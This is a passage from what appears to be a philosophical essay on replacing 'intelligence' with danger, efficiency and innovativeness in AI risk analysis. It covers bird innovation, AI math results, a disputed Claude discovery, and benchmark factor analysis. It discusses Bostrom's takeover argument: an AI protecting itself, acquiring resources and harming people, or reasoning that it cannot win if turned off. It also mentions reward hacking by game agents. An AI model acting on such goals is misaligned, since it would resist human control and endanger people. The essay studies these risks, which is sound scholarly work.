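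Biologists have definitions of both kinds. In *Animal Innovation* (2003), Simon Reader and Kevin Laland define an innovation as a new or modified learned behavior that the population did not have before. This is like Boden's historical creativity, applied to one population of animals instead of all humanity. But to use this definition, a biologist has to know what the population did before, which may take years of observation. Grant Ramsey, Meredith Bastian and Carel van Schaik therefore proposed a different one in *Animal innovation defined and operationalized* (2007). They define innovation as the process that produces a novel learned behavior in an individual, provided that the behavior isn't simply a result of learning from others (social learning) or of environmental induction. Environmental induction means that the circumstances prompt the behavior, as when a drought leads every monkey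 in a troop to dig for water.

In the 1920s, people in Britain began to notice tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps and drinking the cream. Suppose a tit in Belfast worked this out by itself years after a tit in Southampton. Both birds innovated by Ramsey and colleagues' definition, but by Reader and Laland's, the Belfast bird innovated only if the two cities have separate populations. "Compared with other agents" has to mean something like Reader and Laland's definition, since an animal can meet Ramsey and colleagues' definition even if every other animal did the same thing earlier.

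### Counting innovations in birds

The biologist Louis Lefebvre found an easy way to measure innovation in wild birds. Ornithology journals publish short notes on unusual bird behavior, such as skuas drinking milk from nursing seals. In *Feeding innovations and forebrain size in birds* (1997), he and his colleagues collected more than 300 reports of new feeding behavior from Britain and North America. Groups of birds with relatively large forebrains tended to have more of these reports.

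People watch some birds much more than others, so researchers correct innovation counts for research effort, usually by counting the papers on each species and calculating how many innovations they would expect from that number. Suppose the average is one innovation for every 50 papers. A crow with 12 innovations in 600 papers has exactly the expected number, while a heron with 6 in 100 papers has three times as many as expected. The heron therefore counts as more innovative, even though its raw total is half the crow's. The correction can't remove every bias, because an observer who thinks crows are clever may be quicker to report a crow doing something unusual.

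Some innovations also seem to require more cognitive ability than others. A bird can eat an unfamiliar berry, for example, without using a new technique. In a 2009 study of more than 2,000 cases, Sarah Overington and colleagues, including Lefebvre, separated new techniques from new foods. The variety of new techniques in a group of birds was more closely associated with brain size than the group's readiness to eat new foods was.

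In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005), Daniel Sol and colleagues asked whether innovation helps birds in places new to them. They used records of more than 600 releases of nearly 200 species outside their native ranges. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. These species also had higher innovation rates, and Sol and colleagues concluded that larger brains helped birds through innovation rather than through a side effect unrelated to cognition.

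This was a large natural experiment, but it wasn't randomized, since people chose which birds to release, how many, and where. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe argued in *A critique of comparative studies of brain size* (2007) that a correlation between total brain size and one kind of behavior is hard to interpret, because a brain does many things at once. Among fish, however, John Drake found in 2007 that fecundity and parental investment predicted which introduced species established themselves, but brain size did not.

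Later evidence relies less on brains. Simon Ducatez and colleagues (2020) used more than 3,800 records of new feeding behavior and found that more innovative bird species had a lower risk of extinction, mainly because they coped better with habitat destruction. So innovation rates, unlike "any cognitive adaptation that works", are associated with something beyond the behavior biologists counted. A strict pluralist can accept this only if she allows biologists to rank species by how often they do something new.

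### Sixty-eight open problems

With innovative AI, as with unusual birds, people report the successes. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had made ten advances in mathematics and computer science. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company acknowledged that it had also tried other major problems without success, but didn't disclose how many.

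Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", so they chose the problems in advance. Bloom runs a website that catalogs problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were still open. He selected the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult, and the research organization Epoch AI gave five AI models one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

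A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 an attempt, Astra's solutions cost about $10,000 each.

Two successes alone are weak evidence of a difference between the models. If all five were equally good and the successes fell at random among the 340 attempts, both would go to the same model about 20% of the time. Repeated attempts give better evidence. Astra solved one of the two problems in six of six attempts and the other in four of four, while the other models had failed at both. With more money and different setups, it solved three more problems, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

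One of these was a question Erdős had asked in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. He asked how small the largest number can be in such a set of n numbers. The largest number is 8/16 = 0.5 of 2^n in the first example and 7/16, or about 0.44, in the second, and mathematicians had got the fraction down to about 0.22. Erdős conjectured that it can't fall below some fixed positive value, but Astra proved that it can be as small as we like if the set is large enough.

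Lean can verify that the proof is correct, but it can't measure how original the proof is. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solvable by a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Such a solution can be historically new mainly because nobody had tried very hard to find it. One sign of greater originality is that other people can use the solution in their own work. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI proof that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems.

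Whether a solution is new depends on what other people have already done. As SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, an OpenAI vice president wrongly claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 was the first to solve ten Erdős problems. The model had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom's website had listed the problems as open because he didn't know about those papers. The literature search was useful, but it wasn't an innovation in either of Boden's senses. The same mistake is less likely with the 68 problems, because mathematicians have given most of them a lot of attention in recent decades.

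Being first is also weak evidence that other systems lack the ability. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a remark that Sol and Fable have since proved one of the ten results, that nonsofic groups, a kind of algebraic object, exist. Astra is still the innovator, but the later proofs suggest that older models already had much of the ability. They don't show that these models would have found a proof unaided, because knowing that a problem has a solution, and which answer is right, is a considerable hint.

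Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29. Many of these solutions come from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The 17 include solutions by anyone at any cost, so we can't compare this 25% with Astra's 3%. Future models may train on the published proofs, and a model that reproduces one will get the same result as Astra without innovating.

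### Who found the enzyme?

Astra worked on questions that a mathematician had chosen. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) claimed something closer to finding a question. It announced that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

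Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours and collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes. They selected 3,500 for closer study and wrote reports on 20. In viruses that infect bacteria, one copy noticed a long series of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long, next to the gene for one of the enzymes. Nobody knows what the system does or has shown that it can edit genes.

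Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, reports that Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022 and that a company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. He says his group had found the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They hadn't published the finding, but they had shared drafts and data with Claude while using it for their work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about these systems.

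Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts, and that Anthropic's biologists had no access to them. It accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims that only the repeats and a partner protein are new.

Both sides could be right about the facts, because they compare Claude with different groups. The finding seems to be new to the published literature, but if Mestre's account is correct, some specialists already knew it. Similarly, Isaac Newton had worked out much of calculus before Gottfried Leibniz published his version in 1684, but had published very little of it. Historians credit Leibniz with an independent discovery, although he wasn't the first to make it.

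Ramsey and colleagues' definition also helps with the separate question of whether Claude's discovery was independent. Learning about the repeats from Mestre's drafts would be equivalent to social learning, while being steered to the right place by Anthropic's biologists would resemble environmental induction. Mestre raised both possibilities. By October, he thought the second more plausible, according to a CNN report that Scripps News published as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He also said he was not claiming that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and that he could not demonstrate it.

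The best evidence for independence comes from Anthropic itself. In the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that session transcripts show Claude recognizing the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They also trace this behavior to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These findings fit better with Claude having noticed the pattern than with it having recalled someone's draft. But outside experts have not reviewed the preprint, and the transcripts can't show everything Claude learned in training.

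Even if nobody leaked anything, it is also unclear who should get the credit. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that such systems are good at grunt work when experts direct them, and noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. To judge Claude alone, we should subtract what these people contributed. To judge the whole team, we should compare it with similar teams that have ordinary software and the same budget. Anthropic says the search would have taken an experienced scientist weeks or months. On that estimate, Claude may have found sooner what people could have found anyway, which is a gain in efficiency more than in innovativeness.

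The dispute was still unresolved in mid-October, when Anthropic's preprint was public but Mestre's work was unpublished. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his material.

In November, Anthropic reported another finding that raised the question of credit. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of those that form vaults, hollow barrel-shaped particles in animal cells whose function is unknown. They found candidates in bacteria and viruses, and seven of those they tested formed vault-like particles. The biochemist Edward Marcotte was not surprised by the search result, because earlier work had pointed to such proteins, and considered the laboratory confirmation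 the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, said it was hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of Anthropic's money.

### Why defenders care about new methods

Many defenses work by recognizing threats their designers have seen before. Older antivirus programs, for example, compare each file with a list of known malicious programs, so a newly written one gets through until somebody adds it. Vaccines and airport checks also depend heavily on knowledge of earlier threats.

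Suppose criminals attack 100 companies a day. If 95 of them can block a known method, 5 fall victim each day. If none can block a new method, all 100 do, which makes 700 victims if a fix takes a week to arrive. The known method would take 140 days to do as much damage. An innovative attacker therefore gains most before the defenders catch up, and one that can keep finding new methods may prevent them from ever catching up.

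A known method can do enormous harm if defenders are slow. In May 2017, the WannaCry program disabled hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals, by exploiting a flaw that many organizations hadn't patched, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Sometimes attackers can learn of a flaw from the news before there is a fix to install. This happened when a leak revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, a day before the repair was due. In *AI #191*, thezvi describes much of the internet scrambling for solutions.

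The virologist Marc Eloit makes a similar distinction about biology in a comment quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2*. Eloit was discussing cases of suspected misuse that Anthropic had published. He saw nothing in them that people couldn't have done without AI, but thought that AI put known protocols within reach of more people. A system could therefore add to the danger without inventing anything, though Eloit also saw the discovery of entirely new ways to make viruses more harmful as a real risk.

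Innovation alone does not make a system dangerous either. Astra's answer to Erdős's question threatens nobody, and the skuas that discovered seal's milk were at most a nuisance to the seals. Whether a new method is a threat depends on what harm it could do and to whom.

For assessing risk, the most useful comparison is with the people who have to defend themselves, not with everyone in history. A trick that criminals have used for years may be new to a dentist's office with no security staff, and would then work there as well as an original one. An attack that no one has used before can still fail if the victim has a defense that doesn't depend on recognizing the method, such as backups on a disconnected disk. Defenders can also innovate. An AI system that finds an unknown flaw for a software company gives the company a chance to fix it before anyone exploits it.

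## Arguments about AI risk with and without a concept of intelligence

Oldenburg and colleagues want to replace the concept of intelligence with those of danger, efficiency and innovativeness. Intelligence appears in nearly every argument that AI could destroy humanity, and whether the three can replace it there depends on what it contributes to those arguments.

### Bostrom's argument from superintelligence

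The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In outline, he argues as follows:

1. People may well build a machine about as intelligent as a human, and superintelligence could follow soon afterwards.
2. The first superintelligence might become so powerful that nobody could stop it.
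3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake.
4. Whatever its final goal, an intelligent agent usually has reason to protect itself, improve its abilities and acquire resources.
5. So a superintelligence whose goal leaves people out of account might harm or even exterminate them in pursuing it.

Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything into paperclips, including people. Step 3 is the orthogonality thesis and step 4 is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom had already defended both in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

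In the first two steps of this argument, intelligence gives the machine power, and in the next two it is skill at finding means to an end. Neither role requires a single process that all intelligent systems share. Bostrom's book divides the power of a superintelligence into six abilities, including hacking, social manipulation and technological research, and a machine might not need all of them. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung thinks it plausible that an AI system could overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by being better than people in some strategically important domains.

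A pluralist could replace "superintelligence" with a list of abilities, but she would then have to explain why we should expect those abilities to arrive together in one system. Someone who uses the single word "intelligence" can easily assume that they will.

The essay *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* rejects the assumption. It describes intelligence as a resource for solving problems, and today's AI as a pool of models that people can copy, combine and retrain. It points out that learning and doing always go together in normal humans, while developers usually train a model first and deploy it afterwards. On this view, even superintelligent AI needn't be a single agent with a will of its own. If so, we can't infer from a machine's great ability that it pursues a goal. The essay grants, however, that people could build powerful agents and that these would be a security problem.

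### Chalmers's version without intelligence

The usual support for step 1 comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed us at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, points out, this reasoning assumes that intelligence exists and that we can compare it between systems. Strict pluralists deny the second assumption, so Chalmers restates the argument using only specific abilities. He needs two premises:

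- There is an ability G such that we can create systems with more G than we have, and any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
- G is correlated with H, an ability we care about, closely enough that a large enough increase in G will always produce some increase in H.

If both are true, G will explode and H will increase with it, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents this. Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning.

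Suppose people have a G of 100 and can build a system with a G of 110. That system has 1.1 times as much G as its makers, so the first premise implies that it can build one with a G of at least 1.1 times 110, which is 121. The next can reach 133.1, and after 49 generations G is over a hundred times the human level. But if each percentage gain is half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), G never exceeds about 121.

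Dropping the word "intelligence" doesn't settle which of these patterns is more likely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that defenders of the hypothesis, including Chalmers and Bostrom, have given too little support for their assumptions about growth. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the obstacles within the abilities themselves. He answers that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design, as the difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to the computer.

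Arguing from a specific ability instead of intelligence does help with the problem of scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on a given measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Hutter wrote *Can Intelligence Explode?*, his reply to Chalmers, partly to ask what an explosion of intelligence could mean. A specific ability may have more natural units. We could measure programming ability, for example, by the time a skilled person would need for the hardest job the system can do.

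The second premise matters more for the vacuity charge. We care about an explosion because of particular abilities, such as doing science or making weapons. Most of these don't amplify themselves, so they will explode only if they are correlated with something that does, such as G. Chalmers warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in artificial systems. He adds that the correlation needs to hold only within one type of system, and that G might help indirectly. For example, a brilliant programmer who knows no biology could still write a program that can do biology.

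A moderate pluralist can accept all of this. She can even define H as the ability to harm a particular group of people in a particular setting, which makes the argument relational. The empirical question of which abilities increase together then replaces the dispute about whether intelligence is one thing.

### Does the argument use one word for two things?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept the first premise when it refers to general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second when it refers to instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means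 to a given goal. If they are right, the argument is no better than saying that feathers are light and what is light can't be dark, so no feathers are dark.

They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, a system that surpasses us in virtually every domain should also surpass us at thinking about which goals are worth having. People sometimes give up a goal after reflection, so presumably the system could too.

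If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it isn't a threat because it evaluates only positions on the board. To become one, it would have to look beyond the game and take into account that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think that if a system can widen its view as a general does, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it would stop before questioning its own goal.

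Their example doesn't quite support this. The general gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, so she has changed her means and kept her goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, makes much the same point about the paperclip machine. If the machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy the first one and its paperclips unless it adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine would then switch because doing so would leave more paperclips.

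Müller and Cannon also ask why a superintelligent Go player could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "Killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström replies that it could consider the second thought without accepting it. An intelligent system can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from believing that. If "utility" means games of Go won, the second thought is false.

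This answer assumes that the machine measures value by its own goal. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, and a superintelligence might discover them. Dung thinks this wouldn't protect us, because a system could be excellent at moral reasoning and still have no motive to act on its conclusions. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without having some motive to avoid it. Dung replies that, even if they are right, a machine could still say that killing is wrong, without sincerely judging it so, and then kill everyone.

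He also finds some support in how developers train AI. Reinforcement learning can make a system very good at earning almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have gone round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the game. Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire a very wide range of real-world skills from any reward whatsoever. If not, great ability would limit which goals a system can have.

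These replies seem to answer the charge of ambiguity. Müller and Cannon are right that a dangerous system needs breadth, which AlphaGo lacks, but a system can be broad without being disposed to revise its final goals. The argument requires only a system that is better than people at enough strategically important tasks, and whose skill at them doesn't guarantee a harmless goal. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage.

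### What Russell and Mitchell disagreed about

On the Munk Debates podcast, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated whether the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. Russell argued that it is. According to the blog post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, much of the debate was about the word "intelligence".

Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when we give it incomplete instructions. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe on some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so its intelligence shouldn't be called superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could have harmful goals as easily as beneficial ones, and that writing down everything we want in advance is very hard.

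According to the post, Russell used "intelligence" to mean the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to being friendly and helpful. Without the word, they could have debated whether anyone is likely to build a system with the first quality but not the second.

The disagreement is probably about more than words, though. Mitchell's argument also suggests a prediction, that a machine too obtuse to understand a simple request would not be competent enough to take over the world. This could be true whatever we call the machine. But a machine that understands us perfectly might still not do what we want, just as a con artist may know exactly what his victim wants. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about children, who may understand what their parents wanted them to want but follow their own desires.

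Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, find an unspoken assumption that more intelligent AI systems would also be more moral. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that counting good judgment about goals as part of intelligence, or leaving it out, is a choice about values. Developers who leave it out may build machines that pursue any goal they receive, while those who include it may want machines that can object. That is a good reason to state which sense of "intelligence" one is using, but the danger a particular machine poses doesn't depend on how the word is defined.

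### How to find a general factor in test scores

Realists can object to replacing intelligence with a list of abilities. If the abilities rise and fall together, a single score on a general capability factor can summarize them, and that score may predict how a new system will do at dangerous tasks that nobody has tested it on.

Researchers can look for one in four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test.
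2. Rescale every column so that it has the same average and the same spread.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted combination of columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1.

The result is the first principal component. Factor analysis is a related method that tries to separate what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. In the simplest case, where there are k tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

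(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 73%. With no correlation, it is still 10%, since each test accounts for a tenth of the variance.

Some studies have found that a single factor or component explains most of the variance in language models' scores. David Ilić reported in 2023 that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance among 1,232 models from a public leaderboard. Many models on such leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, so the number of independent cases was much smaller. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that the first component explained about 80% of the variance among roughly 100 public models, and the first three together about 97%. But in 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling) described the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one.

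Richard Ren and colleagues applied the method to safety in *Safetywashing* (2024). Their general component explained about 75% of the variance in ordinary benchmarks, and they measured how closely scores on safety tests followed it. Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity followed it closely. Bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) followed it much less. These results fit the rejoinder fairly well for a model's knowledge, but less well for its behavior.

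All these models are now old. Epoch AI introduced a continuing measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in 2025. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as a function of three numbers:

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%, and if a(C − D) is 2, it is 88%. Epoch can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks, provided enough of the benchmarks overlap. But the formula gives each model only one C, so the single dimension is an assumption of the method. When Epoch's Greg Burnham looked for further dimensions in 2025, he found a second one, which separated out models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision. He called it "Claudiness"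 because Anthropic's Claude models had this profile.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues moved further away from a single score in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rated the questions in 63 tasks on 18 scales, according to how much knowledge, reasoning or other ability each question demands, and gave each of 15 language models a profile across the same scales. By matching a model's profile with the demands of a new question, they could predict whether the model would get it right, even when the question came from an unfamiliar benchmark. Their method did better than predictors that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar material. We can't tell from this comparison how much 18 scales improve on one, because it didn't include a predictor based on a single scale.

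### Which systems are in the sample

A general factor also depends on who takes the tests. If we gave a vocabulary test and a running test to children aged four to fourteen, the scores would be strongly correlated, because older children do better at both. If we tested only ten-year-olds, the correlation might nearly disappear.

AI samples often have a similar range, from small models that cost little to train to very large ones. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general part with a variance of 9 and a part specific to that benchmark with a variance of 1. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 9/10, and with ten benchmarks the first component explains 91% of the variance. If we keep only the leading models, the variance of the general part might fall to 1, which would lower the correlation to 1/2 and the first component's share to 55%. So a factor that easily separates weak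 models from strong ones may be much less useful for deciding which of two strong models is more dangerous.

Evidence from animals also suggests caution. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues collected 555 correlations between different cognitive abilities in non-human animals. The average was only 0.185 (95% interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they regard as relatively weak support for general intelligence. If every pair among ten tests had that correlation, the first principal component would explain about 27% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 50% it typically explains in people.

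Comparisons between species can give different results. Simon Reader and colleagues reported in 2011 that a single component explained about 65% of the variance among 62 primate species in five measures, including tool use, innovation and social learning. They counted published reports of each behavior, so they had to correct for how much scientists had studied each species. Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that an individual monkey that is good at using tools will also be good at learning from others.

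### Why a shared factor need not be a single mechanism

A large first component doesn't by itself show that realism is true, because the same correlations can arise without any ability that all the tests share. Suppose three unrelated abilities, A, B and C, vary equally. The first test depends on A and B, the second on B and C, and the third on A and C. Each pair of tests has one ability in common, so each correlation is 0.5, and the first component explains 67% of the variance even though no ability contributes to all three tests. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this kind of argument about human intelligence in 1916.

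Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible, but it can't exclude other explanations of the same correlations. They think this problem carries over from research on people to attempts to find a general factor in AI. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that the dispute over whether the general factor in people is a real capacity or a useful statistical artifact parallels the one between realists and pluralists.

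With AI, an obvious candidate for a common cause outside the models is money. A company with more of it can buy more chips, data and engineers, and use them to improve its model at mathematics, programming and translation at once. The scores will then rise together even if the model uses different methods for each task.

A realist who only wants to make predictions can accept this. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm although it doesn't cause one. But if somebody might interfere with the correlation, it matters why it holds. A developer could train a small, cheap model on little besides breaking into computers, and its general score would then understate how dangerous it was. The score could overstate the danger if a developer removed dangerous biological knowledge from an otherwise very capable model.

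### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives pluralists a more general reply. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the many possible goals and environments.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI's strengths and weaknesses don't form the pattern we are used to. For example, changes to a picture that people can't see can make an image classifier mislabel it. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that classifiers understand nothing. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that suggest the classifiers are responding consistently to real features of the image that are invisible to us. People are fooled by optical illusions too, and we don't take that as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

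An average score can hide uneven abilities that matter for risk. Suppose one system succeeds at 80% of attacks on computer networks and 20% of difficult tasks in biology, while another has the opposite results. Both average 50%, but a hospital worried about its computers has much more to fear from the first system, and a government worried about epidemics has much more to fear from the second.

This is more serious the more uneven real systems are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. Those correlations are strong in most of the benchmark studies, which counts against the reply. But benchmarks consist largely of questions that a computer can present and mark, so they leave out much of what a system might do in the world. With AI, the novices in the biology trials did far better at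 the computer than in the laboratory.

Even if general capability has a correlation of 0.9 with success at some dangerous task, the typical error in predicting that success is still √(1 − 0.81), or about 44%, of what it would be if we knew nothing about capability. The most worrying new model is also likely to be more capable than any in the sample, so the prediction requires the pattern to continue beyond the data. There is some evidence that it can, at least for a short distance. Ruan and colleagues used a pattern found in weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

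### What the three criteria predict together

We can relate danger to efficiency and innovativeness fairly well once we specify who might be harmed. Suppose a criminal has $10,000 to spend on attacking small companies and each attempt costs $10, so he can make 1,000 attempts. If the companies' defenses recognize his method, 2% of the attempts might succeed, or 20. If the method is new to the defenders, 20% might succeed, or 200. At an average loss of $5,000 per successful attack, the damage is $100,000 in the first case and $1 million in the second. Efficiency determines the number of attempts, innovativeness affects how many succeed, and the victims' vulnerability determines how much they lose from each success.

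A general capability score can't replace this calculation, because the score is the same for every victim. It can't explain why a model threatens a small firm more than a bank, or why it threatens the small firm more this year than next year, when the firm will have better defenses.

But the three criteria don't tell us how to find the 2% and the 20% for a system nobody has tested at that task. This is the forecasting half of the objection that "danger" names an outcome. We could test the system directly, but there are too many possible attacks to try them all. To predict how it would do at the attacks we haven't tried, we must assume that success at some tasks helps predict success at others. A measure of capability, whether it is one factor or a profile of 18, makes that assumption explicit and lets us check it.

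None of the studies described here compares the two approaches directly, but a new study could. Researchers would need several dozen models from many developers and two kinds of target, such as small firms with weak security and banks with security teams. They would record each model's general score on ordinary benchmarks that include no attacks. They would also have each model attack both kinds of target in simulation and measure the three relational criteria: the damage done, the cost per success, and the share of successes that used methods the defenders didn't recognize.

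A separate team would then design new attacks of a different type and measure how often each model succeeded. If the same attacks supplied both the predictors and the outcome, the relational criteria would automatically predict best. The researchers should work out their formulas from models released before a certain date, publish the formulas, and then use them to predict the results of later models. They should also count closely related models as little more than one case.

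Researchers could judge each set of predictors by how much it reduces squared error compared with guessing the average for every model. Suppose the general score removes 60% of that error, the three relational criteria remove 70%, and the two together remove 72%. Adding the general score to the relational criteria would then improve the predictions very little. If the two together removed 90%, each would contain much information that the other lacked. If the general score predicted both kinds of target as well as the relational criteria did, it would be the better choice for a first warning, since benchmark results are often available on the day a model comes out.
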